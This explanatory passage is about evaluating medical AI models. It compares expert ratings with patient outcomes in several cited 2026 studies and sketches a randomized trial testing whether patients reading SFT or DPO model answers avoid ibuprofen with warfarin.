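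Ratings can predict outcomes moderately well. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) used an AI model's ratings of surgeons' feedback to predict whether trainees would change their behavior. Given one case where the trainee changed and one where the trainee didn't, the prediction ranked the first as more likely to show a change 75% of the time. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists read transcripts of AI interviews and rated the communication. Their ratings correlated at 0.50 with those of the people interviewed, who were psychiatrists playing patients. For how much the trained model improved on the original, the correlation with the interviewees' ratings was 0.45 for the psychiatrists who read the transcripts and 0.29 for an automatic rater, though the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

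A developer should use expert judgments to decide whether a model is safe and good enough to try with users, and then measure something closer to the real goal. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) separates three measures: the patient's opinion right after talking to the AI, blinded clinicians' ratings of the conversation, and the patient's account two weeks later of how the visit went.

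For the medicines model, the developer could randomly assign several hundred patients to read an answer from either the SFT or the DPO model. The next day, an interviewer would ask the patients which painkillers they could safely take with warfarin. If pharmacists prefer the DPO model's answers but patients who read them choose ibuprofen just as often, the extra training has not yet made patients safer.
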